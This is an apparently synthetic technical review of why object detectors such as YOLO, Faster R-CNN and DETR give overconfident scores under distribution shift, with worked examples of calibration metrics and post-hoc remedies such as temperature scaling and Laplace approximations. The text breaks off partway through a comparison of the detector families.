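# Overconfident object detectors under distribution shift: causes and post-hoc remedies in YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR

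## How detectors score their detections, and what overconfidence means

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that finds objects in an image. It outputs a list of detections, each with a box around a region, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, warehouses and medical imaging systems use detectors, and the software that receives the detections usually treats the score as a probability, which means that about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 should be correct.

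Detectors are often overconfident, meaning that their scores exceed the share of their detections that are correct. Under distribution shift, which is any systematic difference between the images in use and the training images, the scores often stay high while the detections go wrong. Training a new detector is expensive, so many remedies are post-hoc. They take a trained detector and rescale its scores, add a check on its output, or fine-tune it briefly. Most of this work concerns three families of detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR, which compute their scores in different ways.

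### One street image, three detectors

A photograph taken through a car's windscreen shows a pedestrian on the crossing, a parked car on the left, a bicycle leaning on a wall, and a mannequin at the kerb outside a clothes shop. The detector has three classes (person, car and bicycle), and its training data included no labelled mannequins.

Whatever the design, the last step turns raw outputs of the network, called logits, into scores. Two functions do this. The sigmoid takes one logit $z$ at a time, and the softmax takes all the logits for a box together:

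$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \qquad\qquad \text{softmax}(\mathbf z)_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax scores for one box always add up to 1, so one class's score can rise only if others fall. Sigmoid scores are independent, so they can all be low at once.

In Faster R-CNN the scoring has two stages. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, begin with a region proposal network, a small network that slides over a grid of image features. At each of roughly 2,400 positions it considers nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, about 21,600 in all, and gives each a score for "object" against "not object". Some 300 of the best go on to the next stage as proposals. "Object" has a narrow meaning here, namely membership of the trained classes. In training, a reference box counts as an object if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough, and as background if it overlaps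 none of them by much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

If the true box around the pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far right, the boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so their IoU is 0.6. Ren and colleagues label a box as an object if its IoU is above 0.7 and as background if it is below 0.3.

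The confidence score comes from the second stage, which Girshick (2015) had already designed for *Fast R-CNN*. For every proposal, this stage computes a softmax over the trained classes plus a "background" class, and the probability of class $k$ becomes the confidence of a detection of class $k$. If the proposal on the pedestrian yields logits of 4 for person, 1 for car, 0 for bicycle and 1 for background, the softmax gives "person" a score of 0.89.

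The background examples used in training affect how the detector scores the mannequin. Girshick's original recipe draws them from proposals whose best IoU with a labelled object lies between 0.1 and 0.5. These are mostly badly placed boxes around labelled objects. Under that rule, the second stage never trains on a well-framed box around an unlabelled object with nothing labelled near it.

Several proposals will land on the same pedestrian, and the detector has to get rid of the spares. The usual procedure is non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box $M$, sets the score of every other box $b_i$ that overlaps it too much to zero, and repeats with what is left. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, writes the rule as

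$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \text{IoU}(M,b_i)<N_t\\ 0 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(M,b_i)\ge N_t\end{cases}$$

where $N_t$ is a fixed overlap limit. So the scores do some work before anyone reads them. Of two overlapping "person" boxes the one with the higher score survives, even if the other fits better.

YOLO skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in one pass. The original version, *You Only Look Once* (2015), built its confidence score as a product:

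$$\Pr(\text{class}_i\mid\text{object})\times\Pr(\text{object})\times\text{IoU}$$

The network outputs the first factor for each class. It also outputs a single number for the other two combined, trained to equal the IoU with the true box where there is an object and zero elsewhere. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) kept a separate "objectness" score, computed with a sigmoid. It also replaced the softmax over classes with independent sigmoids, because some datasets have overlapping labels (a woman is also a person). If the pedestrian's box has an objectness of 0.95 and a "person" score of 0.90, their product is 0.855.

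In YOLOv3's training, a reference box with no labelled object assigned to it contributes only to the loss on objectness, not to the loss on the class scores. The class scores are therefore not trained to be low on empty road, so objectness alone has to suppress false alarms.

Recent YOLO versions have dropped the separate objectness score. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output of 8,400 candidate positions, each with four box coordinates and one score per class, so the confidence that a box contains a person is simply the sigmoid of the "person" logit. Some recent versions can also skip the suppression of duplicate detections. *YOLOv10* (2024) introduced a second branch for this purpose. During training, one branch matches many predictions to each labelled object, which gives a rich training signal, and the other matches exactly one. Only the one-to-one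 branch runs after training. YOLO26 also has both branches. By default it returns at most 300 detections without suppression, but users can switch to the dense branch and apply suppression for slightly higher accuracy. Chakrabarty lists versions 11, 12 and 13 as still needing suppression. A successor, YOLO27, already appears in the title of *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026).

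DETR uses neither reference boxes nor suppression. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model with a fixed set of "object queries", learned vectors that far outnumber the objects in a typical image. Each query produces one box and one softmax over the trained classes plus "no object". During training, a matching step pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, and the remaining queries are trained to predict "no object".

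For the street image, this means hundreds of predictions for three labelled objects. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that typically only one query per object has a meaningful score. Other queries may predict an equally good box around the same pedestrian, but training has pushed their scores close to zero. The output doesn't mark which query is which, so users have to choose a cutoff. DETR's official demo keeps detections with scores above 0.7, several calibration studies use a threshold of 0.3, and one DETR variant returns the 100 highest-scoring predictions out of 300.

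Such a cutoff is an operating threshold, the confidence below which a deployed system discards detections. Faster R-CNN and YOLO also need one.

### Changed conditions and unknown objects

Two different things can go wrong with the street image. One is a shift in conditions, in which the classes stay the same but the images change. In fog, for example, the pedestrian, the car and the bicycle are all still there but look unlike anything in the training set. Researchers often create such a shift artificially. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz et al., 2024), for instance, tests detectors on a foggy version of the Cityscapes street scenes and on deliberately corrupted photographs.

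In a small example from *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) converted a photograph of a meal to greyscale and ran it through Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. Although the conversion removed only the colour, the detector labelled plates of food as "person", with confidences of 77% and 81%.

The mannequin is the other kind of problem, an unknown object, which is one whose class the detector was not trained on. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example of this too. The same detector labelled an okonomiyaki, a Japanese savoury pancake, as "bowl" at 73% and "pizza" at 78%. It was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, which do not include okonomiyaki.

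The difference matters because a pedestrian in fog still has a correct label, "person", which a better score or a better detector could deliver, while a mannequin has none. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) states formally that every label a detector outputs belongs to the closed list of trained classes. Person, car and bicycle are all wrong for a mannequin, so the only correct output is no detection. If a detection appears anyway, its correct confidence is zero, whichever label it carries.

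Softmax can make matters worse because it scores each class relative to the others. Suppose the mannequin produces weak logits of −2 for person, −6 for car, −7 for bicycle and −6 for background. "Person" is a poor match, but the others are poorer, so softmax gives it a score of 0.96. A sigmoid applied to the same logit of −2 gives 0.12. Sigmoid detectors can also be overconfident, because an unfamiliar object can still produce a high logit. Wu and colleagues recorded large numbers of such false detections, which they call hallucinations, from YOLO, Faster R-CNN and a real-time version of DETR.

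Papers on detectors mostly use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) only for unknown objects, and in-distribution for data that comes from the same source as the training images and belongs to a trained class. Unknown objects and shifted image conditions can occur together, as with a mannequin in fog.

If the mannequin is detected as "person" at 0.8 and the operating threshold is 0.5, the car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there. Valdenegro-Toro mentions the risk that false detections could stop a vehicle suddenly or disable its autonomous mode. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove the mannequin, but it would also remove the real pedestrian whose score the fog has reduced to 0.6, and Park and colleagues call an overlooked pedestrian the catastrophic case. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends letting other sensors take over the braking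 decision when the camera is unsure, which only works if the score drops when the detection is doubtful.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and correctness

Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and their definition of calibration is the one that work on detectors has adapted. A classifier with predicted label $\hat Y$, true label $Y$ and confidence $\hat P$ has perfect calibration if

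$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for all }p\in[0,1].$$

Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network from 1998 came close to this, while a far more accurate 110-layer one was clearly overconfident, even without distribution shift. They suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that this happens because the usual training loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label rises. Once a large network gets nearly every training image right, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing the probabilities towards 1. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less reliable.

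Detection needs one change to the definition. A detector makes no countable decisions about the endless places where it correctly finds nothing, so accuracy has no natural meaning, and precision takes its place:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}}$$

A detection is a true positive if its label is right and its box overlaps a matching labelled object with an IoU above some limit, commonly 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) built the detection expected calibration error, D-ECE, on this basis. The original version can also sort detections by where the box lies in the image, but most later work sorts them by confidence alone. With $J$ confidence bins, $\hat D$ the set of all detections and $\hat D_j$ those in bin $j$, the formula as Kuzucu and colleagues give it is

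$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|\hat D_j|}{|\hat D|}\;\bigl|\,\bar p_j-\text{precision}(j)\,\bigr|$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the mean confidence in the bin. Suppose a bin holds ten detections with a mean confidence of 0.9, and six of them are correct. Precision is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. If the detector made fifty detections in all, and the other forty sit in a bin with mean confidence 0.40 and precision 0.45, then

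$$\text{D-ECE}=\tfrac{10}{50}\times0.3+\tfrac{40}{50}\times0.05=0.10,$$

which papers usually report as 10. The forty modest detections are slightly underconfident and the ten bold ones badly overconfident, and the absolute value hides which is which. For a car that brakes only above 0.8, the figure that counts is 0.3.

D-ECE also depends heavily on which detections it includes. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE when they counted detections with confidence above 0.3, but the best value of all at a threshold of 0.7. The formula also ignores missed objects, so, as Park and colleagues point out, discarding nearly every detection can produce an excellent D-ECE. A low D-ECE therefore means little without the threshold and some measure of missed objects.

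Kuzucu and colleagues object as well that D-ECE takes no account of how well a box fits once it has passed the IoU limit. In one of their images, two cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With the limit at 0.5, the ideal confidence under D-ECE is 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, although the second box is a usable, if sloppy, detection. Their alternative, LaECE0, compares confidence with the overlap itself:

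$$\text{LaECE}_0=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|\hat D^c_j|}{|\hat D^c|}\;\bigl|\,\bar p^{\,c}_j-\overline{\text{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\,\bigr|$$

The superscript $c$ marks quantities computed for a single class, and averaging over the $K$ classes stops common ones from dominating the result. The calculation uses 25 bins. Under LaECE0, the ideal confidences for the two cars are 0.74 and 0.48, and a detection that matches no labelled object, like the one on the mannequin, counts as having an IoU of 0. The confidence is therefore no longer the probability that a pedestrian is present, since a score of 0.6 may mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box is loose.

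For unknown objects the practical task is separation, and it needs measures of its own. Suppose some method gives each box a familiarity score $s$, higher for boxes that look like the training data. The confidence score can serve as $s$, and so can many other quantities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution box outranks a random OOD box, with ties counting half:

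$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\text{in}}>s_{\text{out}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{in}}=s_{\text{out}})$$

Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 asks what happens at one particular cut. Set the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of in-distribution boxes pass, and count the OOD boxes that pass with them:

$$\text{FPR95}=\Pr(s_{\text{out}}\ge\lambda),\qquad\text{where }\Pr(s_{\text{in}}\ge\lambda)=0.95$$

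In one example, twenty boxes are on real pedestrians, cars and bicycles, and ten are on out-of-distribution (OOD) objects such as mannequins. The two lowest familiarity scores among the twenty are 0.31 and 0.42, and the other eighteen are above 0.8. A threshold of 0.42 accepts nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. If the OOD boxes score 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.80, three of them also pass, so FPR95 is 30%. The AUROC is 0.955, because the real object scores higher in 191 of the 200 possible pairs of one real and one OOD object. An AUROC this high can make the problem look nearly solved, even though the threshold still accepts three of the ten OOD boxes.

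Both measures also depend on the boxes being sorted correctly. Wu and colleagues found that around 13% of the objects detected in widely used "OOD" images belonged to trained classes. If one of the three accepted boxes above was really on a car, the benchmark counted a correct acceptance as an error.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling. In its standard form, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, one divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

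$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For a sigmoid detector the counterpart is $\sigma(z/T)$. The network's weights stay the same. To choose $T$, one runs the detector on labelled images it has not trained on and picks the value that makes the correct labels most likely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this search is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. They also prove that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain, except where all classes are already tied. They warn that if the calibration set is so small that it happens to contain no errors, the fitted temperature is zero and the method makes overconfidence worse.

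At $T=2$, the softmax score of the pedestrian from earlier falls from 0.89 to 0.63. Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot reorder them, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling has this property. "Person" therefore remains the top class at any positive temperature, and temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong label.

Temperature scaling can sometimes reorder detections scored with a softmax, but not those scored with a sigmoid, because a higher logit then gives a higher score at any temperature. Suppose one box has softmax logits of 3.2 for person and 0 for the three other outputs, and another has 2 for person, 0 for car and −10 for the remaining two. At $T=1$, the first box scores 0.89 for person and the second 0.88. At $T=2$, the first scores 0.62 and the second 0.73, because flattening the distribution moves probability to three other outputs in the first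 box but mostly to just one in the second.

Scaling doesn't change the order of scores in a sigmoid detector such as a recent YOLO. If the mannequin scored higher than the foggy pedestrian before scaling, it still does afterwards, so the AUROC of the confidence score stays the same. Average precision, the standard accuracy measure, also stays the same because, as Redmon and Farhadi complained, it depends only on the order of detections within each class. For any threshold applied after scaling, a different threshold would have selected the same detections before. Scaling does make the score a better estimate of the probability that a detection is correct, which matters when a planner weighs it against a radar reading.

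A single parameter can't always do even that. The bin with confidence 0.9 and precision 0.6 would need $T\approx5.4$ on a sigmoid detector. The same temperature raises a score of 0.3 to 0.46, because dividing a negative logit moves it towards zero. A sigmoid score above 0.5 also stays above 0.5 at any $T$, so if only four of the ten detections had been correct, no temperature would have closed the gap. Platt scaling, which adds an offset to the logit, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, don't have this restriction.

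Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as those the system will process later. Distribution shift violates this assumption. A temperature fitted on images of clear daytime streets is a constant, so it applies the same correction in fog, even if precision there has halved.

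## The proof that ReLU networks grow certain far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence in some class as close to 1 as one likes. No fixed temperature, however high, prevents this. Papers on overconfidence often cite the theorem, but it explains fewer of a detector's errors than the paper's title suggests.

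### The argument step by step

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, every such unit in a network is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, each layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole path from pixels to logits is a single affine map:

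$$f(x)=Vx+c$$

For each class, the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ and $c$ has one constant $c_k$. When the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, a different $V$ and $c$ apply. The on-off patterns therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own affine map. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling. It holds for batch normalisation after training, because its constants no longer change.

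For an input $x$, the point $ax$ moves away from the origin in a straight line as the number $a$ grows. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the point can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually stay in one.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $a\langle v_k,x\rangle+c_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Its lead over another class $l$ is

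$$g_l(a)=a\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\;x\rangle+c_{k^*}-c_l .$$

The inner product is positive, so the lead grows linearly with $a$, and softmax depends only on these leads:

$$\hat p_{k^*}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k^*}e^{-g_l(a)}}\;\longrightarrow\;1 .$$

The proof requires that $V$ have no two identical rows in any region. If two classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay constant however far the input moved, and softmax might never give either class a probability near 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, and find it hard to imagine an ordinarily trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Almost any input" excludes only the directions in which two different rows give exactly equal values.

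The proof doesn't use the training data. The result holds for any weights that meet the condition, so collecting more data doesn't remove the effect. The winning class depends only on the direction of $x$, whatever the picture shows.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits in the last region is $0.5a+0.1$. Softmax is then the sigmoid of the gap, so the confidence is 0.65 at $a=1$ and 0.99 at $a=10$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at $a=10$ to 0.93, but it is back at 0.99 by $a=20$, so the temperature only shifts the effect to larger $a$. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence outputs doesn't help either, because these outputs have high confidence.

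They also measured how much images of random noise had to be scaled up before an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed in the street.

### How far the proof reaches

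Pixel values have a fixed range, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so no camera can produce an image multiplied by 8.1. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to inputs with such a limited range. Still, when they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. These images are unusual, though, because at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values of uniform noise to the maximum.

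A detector could meet the theorem's conditions more directly through a software fault. If a program feeds raw pixel values of 0 to 255 to a network trained on values of 0 to 1, it multiplies every input by 255. Fog mostly reduces contrast rather than scaling pixel values up. The mannequin's pixels lie in the same range as the pedestrian's, and so do those of the greyscale meal in which Valdenegro-Toro's detector found people, so scaling $x$ to $ax$ does not describe how these images differ from the training data.

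There is evidence that natural shift tends to have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The more an evaluation set differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of classes in the training set. They propose that the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that partly miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. Adversarial inputs, altered on purpose to fool a network, were among the exceptions.

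Confidence can drop as images become stranger and still be far too high on ordinary unknown objects. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. The FPR95 on house numbers was 78%.

The theorem also makes assumptions about the network, and each family of detectors fits them imperfectly in a different way. Faster R-CNN comes closest to meeting them, because its usual versions use ReLUs and its second stage ends in a softmax. But the argument covers only the scoring of one fixed proposal, and the proposals change with the image. The theorem does not determine which class receives the high confidence, and if it is "background", the network becomes certain that the proposal contains no object.

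Recent YOLO models mostly use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as $t\,\sigma(t)$. The two functions differ near zero (at $t=1$, SiLU gives 0.73 and ReLU gives 1) but are nearly the same far from it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that the theorem carries over to smooth functions, so they tested it for GELU, which they describe as closely related to SiLU. They trained small networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, then examined their outputs far outside that interval. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and goes flat in the other, but 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions because they contained units that grow in each direction. These networks had one input and one hidden layer, so they are much simpler than a detector, but the result makes linear growth of the logits in a SiLU network plausible.

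YOLO's independent sigmoids turn such logits into different scores than a softmax would. If the logits far from the training data are $-0.2a$ for "person" and $-0.5a$ for "car", then as $a$ grows, a softmax over the two tends to 1 for "person", while both sigmoid scores tend to 0. Each sigmoid score tends to 1 if its logit has a positive slope in $a$ and to 0 if the slope is negative, so a YOLO detector can give extreme inputs a score near 1 for one class, several classes or none.

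DETR avoids this growth because its transformer uses layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Doubling a very large input therefore changes almost nothing downstream. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof covers infinitely wide regression networks trained to convergence, and outputs also stayed bounded in experiments on ordinary small networks. The paper also shows that the guarantee depends on the training process, because some weights that fit the training data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a gap of at most 5 between the logits of two classes allows a confidence of up to 0.993.

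The theorem therefore explains confident output on inputs of extreme magnitude, mainly in softmax networks without layer normalisation. It does not explain why a mannequin scores 0.8 as a person. A more likely cause is that the mannequin has a person's outline and clothes, and the detector never learned in training to score such a shape as background. The theorem also does not explain overconfident scores for pedestrians in fog, or scores that are already too high on familiar images, which Guo and colleagues traced to the training loss. Some detectors also rely on the background around an object, which is a separate cause of overconfidence.

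### Networks that lose confidence with distance

Growing certainty is not inevitable for a classifier. A radial-basis network builds its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples $x_i$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

Far from every training example, the exponentials and therefore the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. With a single training example, $\gamma=1$ and a logit gap of 4 at that example, confidence falls from 0.98 at the example to 0.52 at a distance of 2. Hein and colleagues proved this behaviour for radial-basis networks in general and called achieving something similar for neural networks an important open problem.

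The paper proposes two changes to training. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) mixes noise images into each batch and penalises the network for its highest class confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel value, to find a nearby version on which the network is as confident as possible, then penalises the network's confidence on that version. On CIFAR-10, neither method raised the test error, and both reduced mean confidence on noise from 0.83 for an ordinary network to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On noise altered to raise confidence, the mean was still 0.99 with CEDA but only 0.11 with ACET.

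The results on real photographs are less encouraging. ACET cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. But training on noise left its confidence at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of object and is the test that most resembles a mannequin in a street scene. The theorem also still applies after ACET training. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

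The same linear growth can make unfamiliar inputs detectable from the network's internal features, even when its scores are confident. An input extreme enough to produce very large logits usually also pushes the features far from those of the training images. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, restates a theorem of this kind for an earlier model, NatPN. If a ReLU network's weights meet mild conditions, a density model fitted to its features assigns almost no evidence to an input scaled far enough, whereas the softmax computed from the same features becomes certain.

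### A Gaussian over the last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) offers a remedy that needs no retraining. Training produces one set of weights, but many slightly different sets would have fitted the data almost as well. Their predictions are mostly similar near the training data but diverge far from it, so averaging them lowers the confidence there.

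The method applies this idea only to the last layer. It treats that layer's weights $w$ as random, with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights $\mu$. The Laplace approximation sets the covariance $\Sigma$ to the inverse of the curvature of the training loss at $\mu$. The variance is therefore small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and large in directions where the loss is flat.

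For an input with features $\phi$, the logit $w^\top\phi$ is then Gaussian too, with mean $m=\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v=\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but replacing the sigmoid with the very similar cumulative normal curve gives a good approximation:

$$\hat p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Take a network with a single feature that equals $a$, and a last-layer weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Then $m=0.5a$ and $v=0.25a^2$. For large $a$ the 1 under the root no longer matters, and the distance cancels:

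$$\frac{0.5a}{\sqrt{1+\pi\cdot0.25a^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{0.5a}{0.5a\sqrt{\pi/8}}=\sqrt{8/\pi}\approx1.60$$

The confidence levels off at $\sigma(1.60)\approx0.83$, whereas the trained weight alone would take it to 1.

The general bound follows in the same way. The mean $m$ can be at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, and $v$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction the data determine best. The size of the features cancels again, so the confidence can't exceed

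$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right).$$

This calculation doesn't depend on ReLU, so the limit would also apply to the class scores of a YOLO model with SiLU. The limit may be very high, though. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would be 0.9997.

Because the denominator is always positive, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no two-class decision changes. Unlike a temperature, however, the correction varies from one input to the next, so it can reorder detections. For example, a familiar box whose logit has mean 3 and variance 0.5 scores 0.95 from the mean alone and 0.94 with the correction. An unfamiliar box with mean 4 and variance 10 drops from 0.98 to 0.86. The correction could therefore, in principle, rank the foggy pedestrian above the mannequin.

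In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, the last-layer method worked well at reducing confidence far from the training data. They tested it on four two-class tasks, using noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 99% to 100% on these images. Temperature scaling left it at 96% or more, while the last-layer method lowered it to between 51% and 68%. The method also lowered confidence on real test images, from 96% to 76% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The size of both reductions depends on the prior variance, a setting they tuned to keep confidence high on validation images and low on noise.

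The theory covers two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise inputs multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a digit classifier's only from 100% to 99.9%. Extending the Gaussian to all layers lowered the digit classifier's mean confidence to 55.6%, but made prediction much slower. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 with the last-layer method and about 150 with the all-layer method.

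The gain was small on real unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was used to separate CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964. The method lowered confidence on house numbers from 63% to 46%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images, so a threshold could separate the two only slightly better than before.

A ceiling below 1 is also weaker than what radial-basis networks achieve. In a second paper, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the growth rates. The mean of the logit grows linearly with distance and its variance quadratically, so the mean and the standard deviation keep pace. Their solution adds an extra variance that is negligible near the training data and grows with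 the cube of the distance. They prove that the confidence then falls all the way to $1/K$, for any number of classes, and the addition works on a network that is already trained. With an extra variance of $0.01a^3$, the one-feature example behaves as follows:

| Distance $a$ | Trained weight alone | Temperature 2 | Gaussian weight | Gaussian weight and cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
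| 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Bayesian methods of this kind have not become standard. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) attributes this to the amount of computation they require, and notes that the Laplace approximation is known to underfit, so its averaged predictions can match even the training data poorly. Miani's alternative varies the weights only in directions that leave the network's output on the training data unchanged, and Miani provides two algorithms that make this practical for large models.

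Detectors pose a further difficulty because one image yields many boxes, and each needs its own uncertainty estimate. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to CenterPoint, which finds objects in three-dimensional point clouds. They estimated the uncertainty of the box coordinates but not the class scores. The standard calculation needs a separate backward pass through the network for each of nine numbers per box, or nearly 900 passes for an average scene, and took 10.6 seconds. Their shortcut runs the detector ten more times with slightly altered weights and measures how much the boxes move, which took 0.54 seconds.

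The resulting warnings are of doubtful quality. With IoU as the measure of error, the shortcut marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, against 14% for the standard calculation. But the other ratios that Zhang and colleagues report imply that it marked about 36% of all boxes as uncertain, so marking the same number of boxes at random would have included nearly as many of the inaccurate ones. The result also depends heavily on the size of the change to the weights. At a step of $10^{-3}$ the shortcut marked 1% of the inaccurate boxes, and it reached 40% only at $10^{-7}$, which is close to the rounding error of the arithmetic most detectors use.

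## Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR compared on shifted images

Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR compute their scores very differently, so one family might well handle shifted images better than the others. Two studies of this question produced conflicting results for DETR. It was better calibrated than Faster R-CNN in the 2022 study, but by far the worst of five detectors in the November 2026 study. Much of the difference comes from which detections each study counted. DETR is especially sensitive to that choice because its training gives a useful score to only one of the many boxes it predicts around an object.

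### DETR ahead in 2022, last in 2026

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, compared DETR with Faster R-CNN, both pretrained on COCO. They left out one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which don't output a single probability distribution over all classes. They tested the detectors on all 80 COCO classes and, after fine-tuning the last layers, on two smaller sets, one with ten traffic classes and one with only giraffes and elephants. For the shifted images, they used photographs of the same traffic and animal classes from Open Images, a separate collection with different sources and image quality.

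Their preferred measure is the marginal calibration error, which checks the probability of every class, including "background":

$$\text{MCE}=\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{|E|}\bigl(\text{acc}_k(B_m)-\text{prob}_k(B_m)\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

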